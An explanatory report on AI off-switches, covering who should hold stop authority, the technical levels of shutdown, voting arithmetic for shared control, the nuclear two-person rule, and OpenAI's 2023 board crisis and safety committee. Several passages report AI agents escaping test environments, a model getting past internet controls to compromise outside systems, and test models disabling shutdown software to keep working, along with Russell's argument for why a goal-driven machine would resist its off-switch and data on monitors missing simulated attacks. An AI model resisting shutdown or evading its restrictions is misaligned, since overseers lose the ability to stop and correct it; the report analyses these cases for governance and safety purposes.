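# Who should hold the off-switch of a powerful AI, and can people check a system that outperforms them?

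## What an off-switch is, and what it takes to use one

An off-switch is any means of halting an AI system, whether by stopping its computation, cutting its access to tools and users, or withdrawing its permission to run. The press mostly calls it a "kill switch", a term from industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants under hazardous conditions. In 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, members of Congress, the governor of California and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic raised the idea of requiring something similar for the most powerful models.

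An off-switch raises two questions. The first is who should hold it, meaning which person or body is entitled to order a stop, and how many holders must agree. The second is whether the power to stop an AI is of much use once the AI works faster than its holders and understands more of what it is doing than they do.

### What there is to switch off

A trained AI model is a set of files full of numbers, called model weights. The files do nothing until a computer loads them onto specialised chips (usually GPUs, processors first designed for graphics), takes in some text and calculates the output piece by piece. Engineers call this process inference. A large developer runs many copies of the same weights at once, in several data centres, and stopping one copy leaves the rest running.

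Most of the current worry is about agents. An agent is a model plus a harness, a small program that passes the model's output to tools such as a browser or a mail account and feeds the results back for the next step. In USA Today, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to a replaceable actor and the harness to a stage. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can send the same requests to another company's model. Nguyen puts the length of a harness at 20 to 30 lines of code, which can run anywhere on the internet.

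So "switching off the AI" can mean quite different things:

| What someone stops | How | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A request or session | The operator refuses further output | The agent's other sessions |
| An agent | The operator blocks its passwords and keys, or ends the harness | Instructions already sent; copies of the harness elsewhere |
| A model, for all users | The developer withdraws it from service | Other models; copies outside the developer's hands |
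| A training run | The developer halts the job | Other runs; weights saved so far |
| A data centre | Someone cuts the power or the network | Copies in other data centres |
| The chips | A signal that permits them to run stops arriving | Chips without the mechanism |

There are products and proposals for most of these levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a kill switch from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. At the chip level, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that every data-centre chip should operate only if it receives a message each minute.

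A stop at one level can also simply move the work elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its unreleased model Astra to higher-security environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

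This is why there is no single plug. The big systems run across data centres in many parts of the world, with backup systems designed to save the work in an outage (The Indian Express, 2026). In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" (you unplug a cable) and a global one almost impossible. Nguyen says that only shutting down the whole internet would be sure to work, which is true of an agent that has already spread. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, if defenders knew where the system was running.

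Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes those models harder to switch off. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run one, and a laptop is enough for the smaller models. An order to the developer does not affect those copies, and neither does a national ban. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that the British government rejected a proposed kill-switch amendment partly because blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing them. Unless the control is built into the chips, a useful off-switch exists only for models whose weights the developer has kept private.

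### The right to stop and the means to stop

Stop authority is the right to order a halt, and stop capability is the technical means to carry it out. A technician in a data centre who can reach the cables has the capability but not the authority, while governments tend to be in the opposite position. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department gave an order about two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and Anthropic itself switched them off for everyone.

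If the company will not or cannot act, officials might try to cut the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where this would be most useful, a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and lawfully. Realistically, they would have to go through the courts. Even then, they would have to find the machines, and on-site backup power has kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The paper also criticises current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide and saying too little about how anyone would carry out the decision.

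Developers have been working on how to switch a system off. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system of the same name for the company's research computers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* explains the steps. Every research job gets an identity number. Before a model produces any output for a job, the software running the model checks that number with Control Room and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. The halt therefore does not depend on the job's own code obeying an instruction. If Control Room fails, all requests fail until it is back. A job can continue for up to 35 seconds after the instruction to stop, because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the traffic. These figures come from OpenAI and cover only its research infrastructure.

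### Four conditions for a stop that works

A holder with both authority and capability can still fail. The holder has to notice the problem, judge it correctly, and decide in time, and the stop then has to take effect.

Using an AI off-switch is like braking for something in the road. The driver has to see the object, tell whether it is a plastic bag or a child, and brake in time, and the brakes have to work. Good brakes don't help if she is looking at her phone, and braking hard for a bag is a mistake if a lorry is close behind. Whoever holds an AI off-switch can make the same two kinds of mistake. A missed stop leaves a dangerous system running, and a false stop halts a safe one. False stops can also do harm. Power grids and financial systems are closely interconnected, and The Indian Express warns that an abrupt AI shutdown could disrupt daily life and even expose systems to cyberattacks.

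NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes an incident at OpenAI in September 2026 that illustrates the four conditions on a small scale. During training, a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. Automatic monitoring detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop by itself, but it didn't. They were confused about whether it should have, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection worked, and the delay came from judging, deciding and finding that the automatic stop had failed. Control Room would have helped with the last of these, but its 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the instruction.

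A different OpenAI rule covers the decision to stop an agent. When the monitoring system alerts staff to an agent that seems to be doing something dangerous, they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. Staff who are still unsure by then have to stop the agent, whereas hesitation in September led to a longer run. The rule presumably also leads to more unnecessary stops.

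The person with the switch may also not know that anything is wrong. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't measure how much the monitoring misses on an ordinary day, but they do show that an alarm may never reach the person with the switch.

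Gulf News's *AI’s kill switch* notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already instructed another system to make. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore advises that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the links between agents and the machines running their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes.

### Wiener's warning and Russell's coffee robot

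The worry about time is older than any of these systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that people can always step in because they made the machine. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He accepted that people can in principle understand whatever a machine does, but argued that they may understand it only long after the machine has finished. He also used the example of a car, which may already have hit the wall by the time the driver reacts.

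Slow reflexes are only part of the problem. Wiener also argued that people control things by feedback, and need information about what is happening before they can correct it. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no signal of their position, so he cannot stand up. In the same way, people with a working switch "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This can happen even without great speed. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

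Nothing in Wiener's factory resists being stopped. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article in Scientific American, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a reason why a machine might. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch the coffee. It cannot do that if someone has switched it off. Disabling the off-switch therefore makes success more likely, and a robot that is good at choosing actions that serve its goal has reason to disable it. The argument applies to almost any goal, and it does not assume that the robot fears death or has a built-in survival instinct. It does assume that the machine can work out that a shutdown is possible and can prevent it, and that nothing in its goal counts against interfering with the switch.

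Some experimental evidence supports this. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave AI agents a series of tasks and set up a mechanism to cut them off partway. Only some of the models altered or disabled the shutdown software and continued the tasks, and the environment was built for the test. Still, their behavior is close to the reasoning Russell described for the coffee robot.

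Russell's proposed remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. If a person reaches for the switch, such a machine treats this as evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, so being switched off serves its purpose. In later lecture slides, Russell describes the machine as deferring to people, asking permission and allowing them to switch it off. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down.

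### What it means for an AI to outperform people

Wiener also noticed that a machine can beat people at a task without being more intelligent than they are. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers programs of his time could defeat their programmers, but they were clumsy in the endgame. Today's systems are also uneven, so the useful measure is the capability gap, which is how far a system exceeds its overseer at a given task. An overseer is a person or an AI that examines another system's work to approve, correct or stop it. Speed matters separately from skill. If a program writes code no better than its reviewer's, but writes in a minute what takes him a day to read, it is too fast for him to stop in time.

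In late 2026, AI systems still rely on people for long pieces of work. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. But in tests in July, OpenAI's models got past controls that people had built to keep them off the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the tests did not compare them with human hackers.

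Research on scalable oversight develops methods meant to let weaker overseers reliably supervise stronger systems, usually with help from AI.

### Who might hold the switch

American lawmakers want kill switches, but Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. There are four main candidates.

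The developer is the obvious candidate to hold the off-switch because it runs the machines and knows the system best. Vermeer told USA Today that a stop has to be quick and well informed, which is easier for an operator than for an official. He also gave the best reason to doubt that the developer would use the switch. Shutting down a data centre halts every customer's work in it, so if the developer isn't liable for the damage caused by leaving the system on, shutting it down may never be rational.

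A government answers to the public and loses no sales when a model is shut down. Bills in Congress would give new duties and powers to the government or to developers. Világgazdaság notes that a state holding the switch would gain serious power over private companies' systems, but that the developers who could hold it instead are racing each other to build stronger models.

An international body could act beyond the borders that limit a national order. States would first have to agree on a great deal, including that all the most advanced chips contain the switch if it is built into hardware.

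Several bodies, such as a developer and a regulator, could also hold the switch jointly so that none of them can misuse it alone. The protection depends on how many of them must consent before a stop, or a permission to run, takes effect. If all must consent to a stop, any one of them can block it.

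## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons and the arithmetic of shared control

Armed forces have spent decades working out how many people should have to agree before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. In the American system, one person makes the decision, but several must act together to carry it out.

### How the United States divides control of a launch

Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. Military advisers may give their views, but they must then pass on the order and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The 2020 edition states that the president does not need their agreement or that of Congress.

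People who handle nuclear weapons work under the two-person rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) says that nobody acting alone should be able to do anything wrong or unauthorised to a weapon. When an order reaches the two officers in the launch centre for a group of Minuteman missiles, they compare its code with a sealed code from a safe that has two locks, and each officer can open only one of the locks. If the codes match, both officers turn their launch keys at the same moment. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes a launch centre where the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. The crew's key turns count as only one vote to launch, and a second vote has to come from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

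Coded locks called permissive action links add a further barrier. U.S. Air Force doctrine explains that they prevent a crew from arming or firing a weapon until they enter an authorised code. American submarine captains could launch without orders from above until the early 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Averted*. A key needed for the launch now sits in a safe on board, and the combination arrives with the launch order.

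All these people check whether the order is genuine, but nobody asks them to judge whether it is wise. The system therefore protects well against a rogue crew but hardly at all against a president who has misjudged the situation. In the 1970s, the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

The second person also has to be competent. U.S. Air Force safety rules require both people to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task at hand, so a colleague who watches without understanding the task doesn't count. That standard would be hard to meet for people sharing control of an AI whose work they don't understand.

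### What happened on the submarine B-59

The most famous case of one person blocking a nuclear launch comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft hunted the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a torpedo with a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead (Drent, 2003, *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*).

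*Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, published by the National Security Archive, describes the scene as Orlov, a radio-intelligence officer on board, remembered it. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments, and men were fainting from the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have started. He ordered the nuclear torpedo readied. Then he consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface instead.

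In the usual account, Savitsky needed the consent of all three senior officers, and Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives this version but notes that the details are controversial. The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that the other three submarines on the mission needed only two officers to agree.

It is far from certain that any such rule existed. Orlov's account describes a consultation but no vote. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010) that the three officers had made a private pact to fire only if they were unanimous. Drent compares two books that relied partly on the same Soviet officers. In one, only a special order from the Minister of Defence could release the torpedo. In the other, which Drent finds less credible on this point,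 captains had oral permission to fire it if the Americans attacked. But the National Security Archive (2012) also reports oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the submarine.

There may also have been a second alarm, after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) published an account of it by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines. In Ketov's account, Savitsky came up into searchlights and gunfire from American aircraft, took this for an attack, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. The signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Peace News describes similar memories from two officers who were aboard.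 Arkhipov's own public account, a talk in 1997, leaves out both the launch order and his part in stopping it.

If Ketov is right, the crew avoided a launch on the surface without the help of any voting rule. Arkhipov had seen something Captain Savitsky had missed, Savitsky listened to him, and a blocked stairway gave them a few more seconds. An officer below deck would have heard only that they were under attack, so his vote would have added very little, even with a formal right to refuse.

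### Why the rule has to be turned round for an off-switch

Under the two-person rule, a missile stays in its silo unless both officers act, so one officer who is asleep or unconvinced is enough to prevent a launch. An AI that is already running, however, continues by default. If two people had to turn keys to halt it, one who was asleep or unconvinced would be enough to leave a dangerous system on.

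Any passenger on a train can pull the emergency brake, and it would be absurd to require a second passenger to agree. An Air Force instruction similarly allows people to break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens someone's safety or the security of a weapon.

The closest equivalent of the two-person rule for an AI is therefore to require several people to agree before the system starts, and again at intervals for it to keep running. Engineers can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key among those people. Shared control then favours safety, because each additional person who has to agree makes it harder to run the system, which is the risky option.

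This assumes that running the AI is the risky option. There is a case for asking a second person before halting an AI that helps balance a power grid, but that case is weak for a research model that no essential service depends on.

### Five holders and one switch

To see how much difference the agreement rule makes, suppose five holders each review the system without knowing what the others think. Each recognises a real danger with probability 0.6 and, when there is no danger, raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

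A k-of-n rule means that at least k of the n holders must agree before the stop takes effect. If each votes to stop with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a stop is

P(stop) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. The one-of-five case is easy to do by hand. Everyone misses a real danger with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so at least one person catches it 99% of the time. False stops work the same way: all five stay quiet with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that someone halts a safe system.

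Now suppose the AI has become better than the switch-holders at the work they are reviewing, so that each holder recognises a real danger with a probability of only 0.2. The table includes this case and keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.05.

| Holders who must agree to a stop | Chance of stopping a real danger (recognition 0.6) | Chance of stopping a real danger (recognition 0.2) | Chance of a false stop |
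|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 67% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 26% | 2% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 0.03% | about 1 in 3 million |

If a majority of the five holders must agree to use the off-switch, they miss almost a third of real dangers even when they are fairly good at recognizing them, and 94% once the AI outperforms them. Requiring all five to agree is close to having no off-switch.

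If each holder has a 0.6 chance of recognizing a real danger, requiring two of five holders to agree on a stop looks much better than requiring three. Whether to lower the requirement to one depends on how common real dangers are and how much harm a false stop does. If something is really wrong in one review in 100, going from three holders to two adds about nine false stops for each extra danger caught, while going from two to one adds about 260. Few companies would accept that many interruptions to catch a misbehaving coding agent, but they might be worth it if the danger were an agent attacking a hospital.

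When a holder's chance of recognizing a danger drops to 0.2, the number of false stops added by moving from two holders to one falls to about 50 for each extra danger caught. So the less the holders understand, the stronger the argument for letting one of them act alone. This holds only if they don't also become more prone to false stops as they understand less, which they very well might.

The choice of default matters even more when holders are absent. If everyone votes, a rule that three of five must agree to stop the system gives the same result as a rule that three of five must agree to keep it running. The results differ if two holders are unreachable. Assume again that each holder has a 0.6 chance of recognising a danger. Under the stop rule, the other three must all recognise it, which happens 22% of the time. Under the permission rule, the two missing votes count against running,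 so one worried holder is enough to stop the system, and the group catches the danger 94% of the time. However, with two holders missing, the permission rule also causes false stops 14% of the time.

### Condorcet's theorem and the danger of being right most of the time

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a mathematical argument for majority voting. He considered an odd number of voters who choose independently between two answers, one of which is correct, and who each have the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the majority in a group of three or more is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and its chance approaches zero.

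Both halves of the theorem apply to the five holders. If each holder has a 0.6 probability of recognizing a real danger, a majority catches 68% of real dangers with five holders, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If the probability is 0.2, a majority catches 6% with five holders and about 1% with 11. When recognition is that low, a regulator who responds to a more capable AI by adding seats to a committee that decides by majority makes the committee less likely to catch a real danger.

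This is easy to miss in the holders' overall record. If only one review in 100 involves a real danger, a holder who recognizes 20% of dangers and raises false alarms in 5% of safe cases still gives the right answer 94% of the time, because nearly all the reviews are of safe systems. A majority of five such holders is right 99% of the time but misses 94% of the dangers. The probability that matters for an off-switch is the chance of recognizing a real danger, and ordinary experience provides very little evidence about that.

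### When five holders count as one

Condorcet's theorem and the table both assume that the holders judge independently. This is probably the least realistic assumption in the example, because holders will usually see the same dashboard or read the same report from the developer's monitoring team.

In the extreme case, all five do what the report recommends. If the report identifies a real danger 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, every rule from one-of-five to five-of-five has those same rates, because all five signatures rest on the same judgement.

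It's more likely that the holders think for themselves but have only the report to rely on. If the report leaves out the relevant evidence in 35% of dangerous cases, no number of careful readers can catch more than 65% of them, except by luck. Five people who relied only on the monitoring that Anthropic tested would all have missed the same 20 simulated attacks.

A capable AI makes this worse if the holders depend on its own account of what it has done, because one misleading log can then lead all of them to the same mistake. Giving the holders different evidence therefore matters more than adding another holder. One might see the AI's own records, another the network traffic, and a third the complaints from outside. Arkhipov had this kind of advantage on the tower. The drawback is that holders who each see only a fragment may never form a majority, so separate evidence works best with a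 rule that lets one or two of them act.

### The unilateralist's curse

An objection to letting anyone stop the system is that the most nervous person will decide. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts whenever her own judgement favours it, the action will happen more often than it should, even if they all want what is best for the group.

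When any one of several groups can act alone, a single group's error of judgement can decide the outcome. Imagine 20 laboratories that have each found the same dangerous result and are deciding whether to publish it. Nineteen may correctly decide not to, but the one that most overestimates the benefits publishes, and the result becomes public anyway. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much.

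If any holder of an off-switch can press it alone, and each independently has a 5% chance of halting a safe system by mistake, the chance that at least one of them does so is 23% with five holders and 64% with 20. The people who run the system will soon learn that most alarms are false, and they may start looking for ways around the switch.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. Members of a group could share their evidence before anyone acts, agree to follow a vote, or each discount their own view, knowing that they would act only if they were the outlier. Sharing evidence helps off-switch holders if there is time. Deferring to the group is riskier because it brings back the majority rule, which has a 6% detection rate when the AI outperforms everyone.

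*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues against the principle and notes that even its proponents concede that the historical record does not support it. The usual story of B-59 is also a difficult case for the principle, because two of the three officers wanted to fire and a majority vote would have launched the torpedo.

The unilateralist's curse is worst when an action is irreversible. A laboratory cannot unpublish a result, but an operator can usually restart an AI. People can measure frequent false stops and reduce them, for instance by requiring two holders, whereas after a missed stop it may be too late to correct anything. This is a good reason to accept the curse for stops that are short and do little harm, and to take it seriously for long ones.

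### Why more guards can mean less security

In a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security.

Each added guard raises the chance that at least one is working for the thieves. If that chance is 1% for each guard, it is about 5% for a group of five. Similarly, every new holder of an off-switch is another person to bribe and another password to steal. If any holder can stop the system alone, an attacker needs only one password to shut down a service that people rely on. But one bribed holder can keep a dangerous system running if all the holders must agree to stop it.

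Sagan also argued that people make less effort when they know that others are watching, which can undo the benefit of adding holders. If five more people join the five holders with recognition of 0.6, and everyone pays less attention because they rely on the other nine, recognition might fall to 0.2. The chance that at least one of them notices a real danger would then drop from 99% to 89%, and the chance of a false stop would rise from 23% to 40%.

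His other worry was that people take more risks when they feel protected. A developer might connect an AI to more sensitive systems, or test it with weaker safeguards, because five people can halt it. This doesn't mean that one holder is best, but each holder needs a particular job, such as watching one source of evidence, and someone should test whether she does it. Unannounced drills with simulated dangers would measure her recognition rate, which is otherwise a guess.

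### A stop that lapses unless others confirm it

One way to address the unilateralist's curse is to let a single holder stop the system only for a short time. Suppose any one of five holders can halt it for six hours, after which it restarts unless at least two of the other four confirm the stop. Each holder can still react at once, but a lasting shutdown needs three people.

Whether this helps depends on what the others learn in those six hours. If they learn nothing, their judgments won't change, and a lasting stop is no more likely than under the three-of-five rule, which catches 68% of real dangers with recognition at 0.6 and 6% at 0.2. If the pause instead lets the other four examine the records properly and judge afresh, with recognition of 0.9, they would confirm almost every justified stop. The whole procedure would then catch 99% of real dangers if the holders' initial recognition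 was 0.6, and 67% if it was 0.2.

A pause is a good remedy when the AI is too fast for people. A reviewer who needs a day to read a program can ask for a day. If he couldn't understand the program in a month, a pause won't help him much, and he needs better tools or a better-informed colleague.

A shared off-switch also needs a default for when the other holders don't respond. One option is to let the stop lapse, so that the AI restarts unless they act. This would be a bad default if the AI might be able to interfere with their messages, since it could end the stop by keeping them from answering. The alternative is a stop that continues until enough of the others vote to lift it. A partial precedent is that several American missile launch centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. OpenAI's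 30-minute rule also treats unresolved doubt as a reason to pause. A stop that lapses may still be better for a system whose absence would endanger people, such as one that a hospital depends on.

A holder could get around the limit by pressing the switch again every six hours, and so keep the system off alone. The rules could prevent this by requiring new evidence for a second stop, but that would also keep a holder who was right the first time, but outvoted, from trying again.

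## OpenAI's board and the company as holder

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later agreed to take him back. The board did not try to switch off any model, but the episode is a useful test of whether a small group with final authority over an AI company can exercise that authority. An order to stop a profitable model would also depend on the company's staff, investors and partners.

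### What the board could do on paper

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital. A few days before the dismissal, VentureBeat reported that the non-profit's board fully controlled the for-profit, and that the board's six members would also decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had a licence only for pre-AGI technology. The board could therefore, in principle, have cut Microsoft off from a powerful system by declaring it to be AGI.

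Three of the directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, had jobs elsewhere and no shares in the company. If the board decided by majority, a dismissal needed four of the six votes. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote for it, so any one of the other four could have blocked it.

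### Four days in November

On Friday 17 November the four announced that Altman was leaving. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the board to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his role as board chair and quit.

By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to hire OpenAI's staff, according to court documents that California Insider describes. On Sunday, Microsoft promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision. Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, signed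 it too. Investors were exploring legal action against the board, and customers were approaching rival companies, which were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers.

By then the board had replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. But Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

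Many of the people pressing for Altman's return had money at stake. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of up to $90 billion in a sale of existing shares. It is hard to know how much this mattered to the staff. In their letter, they complained about how the directors had acted, and many may simply have wanted to keep working for Altman.

### Why the decision did not hold

The directors explained the dismissal under oath in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought in 2024. Musk accused Altman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. According to Newsday (2026), Toner described a pattern in Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, and Sutskever confirmed he had written a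 memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman said he was honest. In Quartz (2026), he calls the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and complains that the board hardly justified it. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury decided Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account is right.

For an earlier review, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. It also said they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or warning to key stakeholders, and had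 not expected to destabilise the company.

The board had trouble meeting the first condition of the four-part test long before November. Its members were part-time, and most of what they knew came from the CEO they were supposed to oversee. Toner has said that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The review casts doubt on how well they judged the information they had. They decided quickly enough, but their decision never fully took effect because it depended on people who refused to cooperate.

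An order to halt a model might have fared better than the 2023 attempt to replace the chief executive. Staff who had seen a model behave dangerously could have sided with the board, whereas the directors gave even their own interim chief executive too little evidence to satisfy him. But a long halt would have directly threatened the company's income, which replacing its chief executive need not have done. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also once said that it wouldn't matter if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, because Microsoft had the data, the intellectual property rights and the capability, according to Windows Central's report on his testimony. If he was right, the board could have ordered OpenAI's own computers to stop while Microsoft kept similar systems running.

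### A committee that can hold back a release

In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, responsible for overseeing safety. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter interpreted the committee's remit broadly, including chatbots that damage people's mental health as well as systems that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

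The committee gained a stronger legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake then worth about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to object, and they obtained conditions in return. Delaware's office will receive advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*).

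The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the fullest version of the terms. The committee belongs to the non-profit and can demand safety measures up to and including a halt to a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract must also give the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of shareholders. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. The memorandum does not let the attorney general halt a model himself, but he can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms.

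Requiring the committee's approval makes the default safer, because a release then waits if the committee is absent or undecided. Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial suggests that OpenAI does wait. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and describes it as encouraging, though OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why. Unlike the 2023 board, the committee has used its power without losing its seats, but it has probably also asked for much less.

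The same critics doubt that the committee can see enough. It consists of part-time board members, and the critics found no public sign that it has its own staff. By September 2026 everyone on the non-profit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreement requires a second director who serves only the non-profit to be in place by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not yet named one. It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the escapes from test environments that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

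Any veto over releases would have come too late to stop that attack, because OpenAI was still testing one of the models involved and had not released it. The approval right may also cover internal tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

The restructuring also weakened the old board's power to declare that OpenAI has reached AGI. An independent panel of experts must now confirm any such declaration, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. This protects Microsoft against a rash or self-serving declaration.

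### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's safeguard acts on the off-switch less directly, through a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove some of the company's directors. The Trust has five trustees, and Anthropic chose arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust holds a special class of shares that gives it this power, and its share of the board seats grows as the company passes milestones of time and funding. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it will eventually choose a majority of the board. Morley, a law professor, and the other two, both corporate lawyers, advised Anthropic on the design.

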